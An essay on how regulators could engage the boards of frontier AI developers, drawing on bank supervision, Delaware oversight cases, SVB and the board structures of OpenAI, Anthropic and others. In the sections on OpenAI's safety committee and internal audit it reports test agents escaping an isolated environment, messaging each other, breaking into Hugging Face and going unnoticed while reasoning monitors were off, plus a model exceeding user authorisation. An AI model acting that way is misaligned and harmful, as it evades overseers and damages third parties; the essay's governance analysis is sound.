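# Regulator engagement with the boards of frontier AI developers

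## What is a regulator doing when it deals with a company's board?

Board engagement is direct contact between a regulator and a company's directors, through letters, meetings or a right to information. Most dealings between governments and companies happen below board level, as when an inspector walks round a plant with its manager or a compliance department files a return. Bank supervisors rely on such contact too, but they also write to and meet the directors.

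Regulators could do the same with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. One large difference is that a bank's directors know regulators can, as a last resort, help take away the bank's licence. An AI company's directors face no such threat, because no American law requires a licence to train an AI model. It is an open question whether regulators can still change what the company does by talking to its directors.

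### Directors and managers

A company's board is the group of directors who appoint and oversee its chief executive and have final legal responsibility for its direction. Full-time managers run the company from day to day, while most directors have other jobs and meet several times a year. The directors read papers that managers have prepared and decide the largest matters, such as a merger or the chief executive's pay. The two groups overlap, since a chief executive often sits on the board and sometimes chairs it.

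The board of the aircraft maker Boeing is unusually well documented because shareholders sued its directors over safety and the court reviewed the board's papers. According to the judge's account in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), the twelve directors met at least every two months and discussed airplane safety every time. They left closer scrutiny to committees, small groups of directors that each handle one subject for the full board. One of these, the Aerospace Safety Committee, held twenty-three or more meetings in the roughly two and a half years from January 2022. By most standards this board was attentive, yet its safety committee met only about three times every four months, at a company with more than 150,000 employees.

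All the members of that committee were independent directors. An independent director is not a manager or employee and has no tie judged likely to compromise their judgment. The second condition causes most of the difficulty. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, Delaware's Supreme Court considered a director named W.J. Rankin, who had retired from the company in 2014. The chief executive's father had hired Rankin in 1981 and later made him chief financial officer, and the family had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a university building after him. The court doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive. A regulator looking for an independent director would do well to check directors' biographies as well as their job titles.

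Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have defined directors' duty to oversee the company, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 decision. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal compliance and the company's central risks to the board's attention, and they must not consciously ignore what they learn from it. The law firm Skadden (2019) highlighted the Blue Bell court's minimum requirement that the board "try". A breach is hard to prove because, as Zurn explained, directors are liable only for bad faith, which means knowingly neglecting the job, and even gross negligence falls short of that. Courts defer to directors on ordinary business risk, but not on the risk of breaking the law, where directors have no discretion. A regulator normally cannot bring the claim because it belongs to the company. Shareholders usually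 bring it on the company's behalf.

### Supervision and its neighbours

Officials who write to a board or meet its members are usually supervising the company. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Wills defines supervision as the combination of powers to gather non-public information and discretion over how to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal risk assessments, interview staff at any level and look at a new product before the bank sells it. If something worries them, they can give informal advice, demand changes, delay a launch or take formal enforcement action.

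Supervision differs from rule enforcement and criminal investigation. Rule enforcement involves checking whether a company broke a rule published in advance, whereas a supervisor may object to a practice that breaks no specific rule if it looks likely to end badly. A criminal investigation starts from a suspected offence, and once it begins, frank talk becomes risky for the company and its lawyers tend to take over. A supervisor can ask questions without suspecting an offence and expects to keep asking them.

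A licensing regime is a law that forbids an activity without official permission. Officials can attach conditions to that permission, and can suspend or withdraw it. Licensing determines who may carry out the activity, whereas supervision monitors those who do. The two are combined so often that it is easy to credit one with the other's results. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose certification American airliners need, could act without persuading Boeing's directors. It grounded 171 aircraft and capped production of the model at thirty-eight a month until Boeing's corrective plan satisfied it.

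A regulator's legal backstop is what it can lawfully do if a board refuses a request. It may be as strong as the FAA's or as weak as a power to publish a critical report. Wills would give AI supervisors a strong one through a statute that bars companies from certain kinds of development unless they submit to supervision. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and much-discussed paper, instead started from standards for developers and from registration and reporting requirements that would let regulators see what developers were doing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should be written around large developers as companies rather than around particular models or their uses. If they are right, the board is an obvious body for a regulator to write to, since it is ultimately responsible for the company as a whole.

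Wills acknowledges that officials with wide discretion can be arbitrary, and that companies may struggle to know what would satisfy them. Officials can also grow too deferential to the industry they supervise, especially where companies pay far higher salaries than governments do. The longer article behind the essay, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only where no other approach can do the job, the goal matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision could work. Private conversations with directors deserve at least as much caution, because outsiders have almost no way to tell whether an official was too harsh or too friendly.

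### Letter, meeting, information

Suppose that a bank supervisor discovers that a bank has been lending to property developers on the strength of valuations several years old.

The supervisor can send the board a supervisory finding, which is a written statement that something is deficient and that the bank must correct it, usually by a set date. The directors then have to answer for the valuations themselves, or at least make sure that somebody does.

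The supervisor can also hold a private session with independent directors, without managers present. There it can usefully ask less formal questions, such as whether the directors had heard about the valuations before the letter came and whether anyone on the risk committee had asked about them.

The remaining channel is information rights, which are enforceable entitlements to receive, request or inspect a company's documents, data, staff or meetings. The supervisor can use them to obtain the papers sent to the risk committee over the past year and check whether the valuations appear in them, because the directors' recollections may not match the papers.

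### Why go past the managers?

The best argument for dealing with the board directly is that managers control what directors hear. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, shows how badly that can go, although the facts come from a shareholder's complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage of the case. In July 2009, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found condensation dripping into ice-cream cartons at the company's Texas plant and reported it directly to Paul Kruse, the chief executive. They returned the next May and cited ten violations to him, including a condensation drip. State inspectors found problems at other plants. The company's tests for listeria, a bacterium that can kill, came back positive five times in 2013 and ten more times in 2014.

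Very little of this reached the board. The minutes for April 2014 record a good report from the state's environmental regulator, and in September a manager told the directors that a sanitation audit had gone well. The directors first discussed listeria in late February 2015, two days after the company began recalling products. Three people died in the outbreak. As Strine noted, the board had no committee for food safety, set aside no regular time to discuss it and did not require managers to pass on safety reports. The inspectors had done their work and told the company what they found, but they told only one person there, arguably the wrong one.

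Directors can also replace the chief executive, which nobody below them can do. A board is doing its job when it sides with a regulator against the chief executive, whereas a compliance officer who does so risks their career. How much this helps a regulator depends on who the directors are. From 2014 Kruse both chaired Blue Bell's board and ran the company, so a letter to the chairman would have gone to someone who already had the inspection reports.

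Another argument for dealing with the board is that a director who has been told of a problem cannot later plead ignorance. The Boeing ruling suggests that this argument is weaker than regulators might hope. Boeing's compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the FAA had sent the company letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The shareholders said that this should have alerted the board to missing records of parts that workers had removed. Zurn disagreed, because nothing in the complaint showed that the directors knew what those letters were about. On that reasoning, a director may be almost as well protected as before if a management report mentions only that a regulator has written. Directors would find it much harder to claim ignorance if the regulator wrote to them directly and named the violation.

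Even directors who clearly know about a problem have considerable discretion in how they respond. Boeing's board heard repeatedly that workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and by 2023 the company's efforts had brought no meaningful improvement. The judge saw this as a risk that managers were working on, and saw no bad faith in the board's leaving it to them. Two decisions from 2025 went the other way. Yim, Cohen and Weiden's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* contrasts the ruling with one about Regions Bank, where the directors took a year and a half to end illegal practices while they considered how to replace the revenue. The court found that the delay supported an inference of bad faith. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes the other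 decision, in which most of the claims that a drug company's directors and officers had failed to oversee FDA compliance survived a motion to dismiss.

A warning adds most to a director's legal exposure when it concerns a breach of law and the board then fails to act on it. If a regulator warns about an AI danger that no statute addresses, a Delaware court may well treat it as business risk and defer to the directors' decision. The warning might still persuade the directors to act, since they care about their reputations and some presumably care about the danger, but the threat of a *Caremark* suit would add little pressure.

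### What part-time directors can know

The main reason to doubt all this is that directors know less than the managers they oversee. They have less time, and nearly everything they read comes from the people they are supposed to be checking. Boeing had done most of what reformers ask for. Its safety committee was independent and expert, and it received a stream of reports on defects, suppliers and incidents. A door panel still came off one of its planes because workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and nobody put them back. None of the workers that day had experience opening and closing such panels, and they did not record removing the bolts. It is hard to think of a question a director could have asked in a board meeting that would have revealed this.

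Directors who know less than management are also more likely to defer to it. When Blue Bell's directors finally learned about the listeria, they left the response to management. In late March 2015, as the recall widened, they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and his team. Less than a month later, the company recalled all its products.

But the regulator can inform the directors itself, and I think Blue Bell supports this point as well. FDA inspectors knew about the dripping pipes years before the board heard of any problem, and mailing each director a copy of their findings would have cost only postage. When someone outside management has facts that the directors lack, going to the board can close that gap with little effort. It helps much less when nobody has the facts, as with the missing bolts, or when the directors have them and trust the managers to cope.

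Frontier AI may resemble the less hopeful cases more than it resembles Blue Bell's. The FDA had its own inspectors and knew what a clean ice-cream plant looks like. In AI, as Wills points out, the companies have more expertise than the government does. A regulator with no independent knowledge of a developer's models could tell the directors little that their managers had not already told them. In a private session, the regulator and the directors, both outsiders, could easily end up discussing only what management had shown them both.

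## What can the boards of frontier AI developers do?

Any of these boards could stop the release of an AI model. Managers act on the board's authority, so a majority of directors can overrule them on a launch, as they can on a merger. The boards differ in who chooses the directors, who can remove them, and whether a safety committee can act without first persuading the rest of the board.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can remove them | Who can stop a release at board level |
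|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of the nonprofit that controls the company | The nonprofit's board | The company's board, or the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | An independent trust chooses a majority; the founders have most of the votes on the rest | The trust, for the directors it chose | The full board |
| Alphabet | Shareholders; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have most of the votes | Shareholders | The full board |
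| Meta | Shareholders; founder Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes | Shareholders | The full board |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Shareholders; founder Elon Musk has most of the votes | Shareholders | The full board |

Anthropic's row follows the structure that the company set out in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public.

### Founders who control the votes

At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the founders own shares that carry more votes than most other investors' shares. That lets them decide who sits on the board while owning less than half the company. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder is also the chief executive, so he picks the people who are supposed to oversee him.

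The extra votes make no difference inside the boardroom, where each director has one vote. If a regulator persuaded Meta's independent directors that a new model was too dangerous to release, they could outvote Zuckerberg and delay the launch. He could then replace them when their seats next came up for election, and they would know this when they voted. The regulator might gain only a few months, although that could be long enough to fix a specific flaw. The directors could also resign in public, which would embarrass the company but leave Zuckerberg in charge.

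Founder control can also help a regulator, because an official who persuades the founder has little need to persuade anyone else. At these three companies, independent directors are probably more useful to a regulator as sources of information than as a way to overrule the founder.

Their boards also oversee much besides AI. Alphabet's directors are responsible for a search engine and an advertising business, and SpaceX's for rockets and satellites. Schuett (2023) reviewed the public record in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* and found that the leading developers did not seem to have a board risk committee. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, had an internal Responsibility and Safety Council, but it dealt mostly with the company's ethics principles. When a board has no risk committee, risk oversight usually goes to the audit committee, whose main work is checking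 the accounts.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders will control a smaller part of their board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public, is dated 26 October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that it creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale.

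The holders of two of the other share classes decide who sits on the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, owns a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Founder LLC owns a single Class F share that gives Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder who stays has one vote on how to use that share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot control it alone.

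A regulator who persuaded the independent directors but not the founders would be better placed at Anthropic than at Meta. Anthropic's founders cannot use their shares to vote on the directors the trust elects, so those directors could hold out against them for longer. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

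Until recently the trust's majority was weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October 2026, before the filing. The trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats but had left one empty. Its three directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three were Amodei, his sister Daniela and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected. Amodei could break ties as chief executive, so he would have won a three-to-three split between those groups. The trustees could have changed that by filling the vacancy.

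Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, the kind of committee that Schuett found missing. Its members are Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to a Reuters account of the filing carried in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The account mentions no power to stop a release, which suggests that the two would have to persuade the full board to stop one.

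A regulator would also need to choose carefully whom to write to. Daniela Amodei is both Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, so a letter to the chair would go to a manager, as it would have at Blue Bell. Hastings, the lead independent director, would be a better choice. Because the trust controls the board, stock-exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

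It is unclear how secure the trust is. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. loops had found no such override in the company's earlier certificate of incorporation and assumed it was in the unpublished trust agreement. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust could protect directors from the founders only if employees did not side with the founders. He also thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, although the company intends the five trustees collectively to have expertise in AI safety and national security.

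Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Its directors may give up profit for safety, but they may also take profit into account. OpenAI's directors have less freedom in how they weigh the two.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which makes and sells the AI. Each has its own board. Their relationship rests largely on the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI of 27 October 2025 on the terms of its restructuring. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, though that power is not stated to be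 exclusive. Both powers last as long as the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up.

The memorandum's most unusual rule, in paragraph 8, requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If a regulator warned the directors that a model was unsafe, they could not properly reply that a delay would cost too much. They could still reply that a delay would harm humanity by letting a less careful rival get ahead. Some directors may sincerely believe that, and it would be very hard to prove that a director who gave this reply had profit in mind.

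The rule's scope is also unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by two advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue. Launching a model that can find flaws in software presumably qualifies, but it is unclear whether signing a contract with the Pentagon does.

The nonprofit is supposed to check that the company keeps to its mission, but mostly the same people run both. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, reports that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If removing a company director takes a simple majority of the eleven, at least four of the six votes must come from that director's fellow members of the company's board.

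One advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards know more about the company than directors who sit only on the nonprofit's. On safety, both boards are supposed to put the mission first, so in principle a director with two seats faces no conflict of duty. In practice, a director who has helped plan a product launch for the company is unlikely to take a fresh look at it for the nonprofit. The memorandum requires directors with two seats to take annual training on their duties to each board, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides together with outside lawyers.

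The memorandum also requires most of the company's directors to be independent (paragraph 15) and only independent directors to sit on its committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance (paragraph 16). The company's board decides who counts as independent. The board easily passes a narrow test, since Sam Altman, the chief executive, is the only manager on it. Some directors might not pass the broader test that the Delaware court applied to Blue Bell's Rankin. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the director Adam D'Angelo holds shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that buy enough from OpenAI for it to profile them on its website. These ties don't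 show that any director put a business interest first, but a regulator would want to know about them before a private session.

Even a board with full formal powers may be unable to use them. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors voted to dismiss Altman because he was "not consistently candid" with them. Caputo (2024) recounts in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that Altman was back within days and most of those directors soon left. Unlike Zuckerberg, Altman had no controlling block of votes, but he prevailed after an outcry inside and outside the company. Any director thinking of siding with a regulator against a popular chief executive will probably remember this.

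### A committee that can halt a release

Within OpenAI, a regulator would most want to reach the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI (2024) set it up in May 2024 to advise the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it. OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and now chairs the committee. In September 2024 the nonprofit's board gave the committee authority to oversee safety in how the company develops and deploys models.

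Paragraphs 9 to 11 of the California Attorney General's memorandum preserved that authority and put some of it in writing. The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and receives all the information the board regularly gets. He must also receive any other information on AI safety and security that goes to the board.

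The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the approval right covers. The memorandum explicitly lets the SSC halt releases, but some of the worst risks arise before release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A committee that reviewed models only when they were ready for release would have been too late to prevent this. The approval right may well cover internal testing too, but outsiders cannot confirm that without seeing the contract.

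The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by requesting more data before its final review, and that he had met no pushback.

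This matters because it is sworn testimony that a board committee has changed when a frontier developer released its models. But it reveals little about how the SSC would fare in a serious dispute. Kolter was describing his own committee, and the review omits which models were delayed, why, and for how long. A lack of pushback could mean that the managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

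Later events are no easier to interpret. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems explains that the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. The report does not mention the SSC, which may have insisted on the decision, approved it or only heard about it afterwards.

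### Paul Christiano and the missing staff

Paragraph 14 of the memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have at least one director besides the SSC's chair who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, with several weeks left, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He has joined the SSC and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The other nine directors sit on both boards, so only he and Kolter could serve on the committee without also sitting on the company's board.

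In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a meaningful risk that AI progress will lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He adds that joining the board does not mean he endorses OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

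He also advises the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. Someone like him could bring a board the independent knowledge that most regulators lack. But in his government role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, to avoid a conflict of interest.

One expert cannot read everything a company produces. Not For Private Gain argues that the SSC needs its own staff because its members are part-time, and it found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to run its charitable grants, but in early September it still had no chief executive.

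OpenAI does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. The closest it came was Taylor's testimony at the same trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he indicated that it did not and described it as a "grantmaking organization". He said the company was the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety". *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents. OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of its approach to safety since those incidents.

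Taylor's position is more reasonable than the critics suggest. The company employs the people who understand its models, and a second safety department at the nonprofit would struggle to keep up with them. Paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company to lend the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. But those staff would still have careers at the company they were helping to check. The same paragraph gives the nonprofit's board the final say if the two sides disagree about what it needs, which weakens any excuse for having no staff. If the SSC is short of help, the nonprofit's board could request more. Nine of that board's eleven members also sit on the company board that would receive the request.

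### How bad news reaches a director

Kolter has the right to see what the company's board sees, but managers choose what to show the board. In October 2024, Caputo traced how a warning about a dangerous model would be passed up inside OpenAI. A technical team tested the model and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to raise the matter with the company's leaders and the board. Altman, the chief executive, appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and nothing protected them from removal. The directors were supposed to act as a check on Altman, but they relied on information from people he had chosen.

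The Hugging Face attack shows that a warning can also get lost much lower in a company, without anyone wanting to hide it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff noticed in May that agents on separate tasks were sending each other messages, but did not grasp what it meant. On 27 June the company's responders connected suspicious activity to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. After the attack, the company took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier signs.

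Schuett recommends an internal audit function, which banks and most listed companies already have. This team works inside the company but reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. Product teams manage their own risks, and risk or compliance staff support and challenge them. Internal auditors are independent of both groups and check whether the whole arrangement works. If a chief risk officer reported that a model's dangers were under control, for example, the chief auditor would advise the directors on how far to trust that report.

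At an AI developer, auditors could sit in when researchers discuss worrying test results, since people under pressure to launch may play down the results. The auditors could also hire outside hackers to test the company's security, and could interview staff to see whether the company was following its own safety framework. Engineers could bring them concerns that managers had dismissed. A regulator would also benefit, because it and the directors could discuss findings that managers had not written.

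Such a team might have helped before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring software, which looks for signs of trouble in the reasoning that models write out as they work, was not running on the tests in question. An auditor could have asked which tests the software covered without foreseeing a new kind of attack, and the gap would have been easier to find than four missing bolts on an aircraft. But the question would have done little good unless the auditors had asked it before July and the directors had insisted on a fix.

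*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the models themselves, of surrounding systems such as monitoring and access controls, and of governance, meaning who makes decisions and how warnings are escalated. Model audits give the most direct view of dangerous abilities, but they need scarce experts and go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer, but a company with excellent committees could still have a dangerous model. Major releases came about every 110 days, according to figures the paper cites, so three could come out between yearly audits.

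Secrecy is another difficulty, because auditors who can look at code, logs and unreleased models will produce better reports, but each additional person with access could leak or lose something valuable. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which a chief auditor employed by the company brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are already expected to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance, but they can choose who.

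Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors are good enough to spot problems. Capture seems the most serious of these for a founder-led company, where the chief executive may influence the auditors' budget and careers whatever the formal reporting lines. Caputo's proposals for OpenAI's safety staff would help here. The board would ratify their appointments, they would be protected from removal, and their funding would not depend on the company's growth.

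Outsiders may do some of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 2026, announces that four research organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The assessors do not depend on Altman for promotion. The important detail for directors is whether the assessors can bring them bad news without going through management first.

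## What does a regulator's letter to a board achieve?

A letter is the simplest way for a regulator to give directors bad news without relying on their managers to pass it on. Bank supervisors send such letters routinely. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* shows that the 41 largest banking groups it supervises had 457 unresolved supervisory findings at the end of 2025, or about eleven each. State attorneys general and senators have also written to AI developers, but they have much less power over them than bank supervisors have over banks.

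### How a finding reaches the directors

The bank described earlier relied on old valuations when it lent to property developers. Examiners would probably discover this by reading loan files. When they finish, they hold an exit meeting to tell the bank what they found. Under Federal Reserve guidance, examiners should record who attended, which significant findings they discussed, what the managers thought, and any views the directors gave.

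The examiners then write up the finding. The Federal Reserve's 2013 guidance, *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings*, defines two grades of finding. The bank must fix a "matter requiring attention" within a reasonable time and a "matter requiring immediate attention" at once. The urgent grade covers serious threats to the bank's safety, significant breaches of the law, and older criticisms that the bank has neglected. The stale valuations would probably get the lower grade, unless examiners had criticized them before.

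Examiners generally address the report to the board or to one of its standing committees, such as the risk committee. Under the guidance, directors may leave the repair work to others, but they should know about significant problems and answer for them. Examiners must write that the board or the bank "is required to" do something. In an earlier version of the guidance, from 2008, the Federal Reserve also wanted each letter to make clear whether the directors had to act themselves or could delegate. The distinction is useful because managers can order new valuations, but the board has to decide whether to cut the chief executive's bonus for letting old ones accumulate.

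A finding also has to be specific. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, a memo to the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff, Guynn and Williams (2026) want a typical bank employee to be able to see what is wrong and how things would look once the bank had fixed it. "Obtain an independent valuation, less than a year old, for every property loan above $5 million" would meet that standard, but "Improve the valuation process" would not.

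Each finding comes with a deadline, and fixes that take a long time also need progress targets. The board must reply in writing with its plan. This reply may be the most valuable step, since a careful director will want to question the managers before committing to the plan, though a careless one can sign whatever the managers have drafted.

The finding stays open until examiners confirm that the bank has dealt with it. They can check this themselves or rely on the bank's internal auditors. Guynn and Williams now tell examiners to rely on the auditors unless the audit team is weak or missing, or has not checked the fix. If an AI developer had no internal audit function, its regulator would have to check the work itself or find someone else to do it.

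If the bank does too little, examiners can raise the finding to the urgent grade, lower the bank's confidential rating, or negotiate a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement. The next step is formal enforcement action. The directors' response can also affect supervisors' view of the board. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness*, which covers banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, describes effective risk and audit committees as asking how quickly managers are fixing serious or persistent findings.

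Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, concentrates on fewer problems. According to its published approach to banking supervision, it writes to each bank's board about the small number of risks that worry it most and on which it wants action. The Senior Managers Regime also makes named people, including the chair of a bank's risk committee, accountable for particular responsibilities, so a supervisor can easily work out which director should answer a letter.

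### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed even though regulators had given it dozens of findings. It served technology companies and their investors, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as their deposits grew. Most of the deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, and the bank invested much of the money in long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and customers began to withdraw their deposits. They withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and California's banking regulator closed the bank the next day.

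The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision seven weeks later. In the cover letter, Michael Barr, its head of supervision, blamed the bank's managers for mismanaging basic risks, its directors for failing to hold them to account, and his own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, and examiners had warned it about the right subjects. In November 2021, sixteen months before the collapse, they issued six findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back. In May 2022 they issued three urgent findings, one of which was that the board had not made sure managers built risk controls suited to a bank of that size.

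Supervisors told the directors that something was wrong, but managers told them much less and did not properly highlight the liquidity problem in their updates until November 2022. According to the Federal Reserve, the board often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise. One director told supervisors that controls always lag growth. The managers had little financial reason to disagree, because their pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, regardless of risk. In April 2022, when the bank was breaching its own limit on interest-rate risk, they changed the assumptions in the model instead of reducing the risk.

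The supervisors also sent mixed messages. They gave the bank's liquidity their highest rating in May 2021, six months before the six findings, and still rated it satisfactory in August 2022. A director who wanted to dismiss the findings as technicalities could cite those ratings. Examiners also noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in three successive annual examinations, but raised them only in conversation or as written advice. They did not issue a formal finding until November 2022, four months before the bank failed.

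Escalation took even longer. In the autumn of 2021 supervisors considered rating the bank's governance as deficient, but decided they lacked enough support to overturn a satisfactory rating only a few months old. They showed the lower rating to the board in July 2022 and issued it formally in August. Staff at several offices then spent more than seven months drafting the memorandum of understanding that normally follows such a low rating, partly because they wondered whether upcoming examinations would add to it. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed, according to the Federal Reserve.

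An agreement in late 2021 would have come before interest rates rose, when the bank could probably still have sold its long-term securities without a ruinous loss. By August 2022 the same demand would have been much harder to meet. Supervisors told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. The dates alone show the long delay, but this explanation for it deserves some caution, because it came from the staff whose work was under review and shifted part of the blame to the policies of earlier leaders.

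The letters had some effect. Supervisors had issued 54 findings since 2019 and must have closed roughly twenty of them by March 2023. But the bank's directors and managers could fix individual faults without changing the strategy that made the bank fragile. The supervisors had the power to insist on a change of strategy but did not use it in time.

### Should every finding go to the board?

By a rough count, only seven of the 31 open findings were about liquidity or interest rates, the risks that brought the bank down. About a dozen concerned computer systems and data security. Twelve findings were marked urgent, but only two of those were about liquidity, so the marking didn't help directors much. A part-time director could have read every page and still not known which problem might cause the bank to fail.

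Bank boards had to review and sign off on their managers' response to every regulatory finding, and a large bank could have a hundred or more open at once. Banks had complained about this for years, and Banking Exchange reported that the Federal Reserve conceded it was "almost surely distracting" directors from other work. The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors* (2017) suggested sending most findings to senior managers. The board would receive a finding for action only if it concerned how the bank was governed or if managers had failed to fix the problem. Directors would still have to hold managers to account.

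This proposal again lets managers control what the board hears, at least until they have visibly failed. At Blue Bell, the inspectors told the chief executive about the dripping pipes, and the directors did not hear about them for years. A sensible compromise is to copy the board on every serious finding but ask it to act on only a few. The Federal Reserve (2021) eventually revised twelve of its guidance letters on boards, withdrew nine and kept six. Its recent account of supervision still describes findings going to both managers and directors.

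American regulators have since tried to reduce the number of findings. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. This narrows what examiners can require, although Michelle Bowman, who now leads the agency's supervision, said in a release by the Federal Reserve (2025) that it was "sharpening" its focus rather than narrowing it. Under Guynn and Williams's memo of April 2026, a finding about a bank's safety requires "a significant probability of significant harm" to its finances, or significant harm that has already happened. Weaker concerns, and most problems that the bank discovers itself and promptly starts to fix, become "observations", which do not bind the bank. The Federal Reserve has also been reviewing its outstanding safety findings since February 2026, and has closed or downgraded some that did not meet the new standard.

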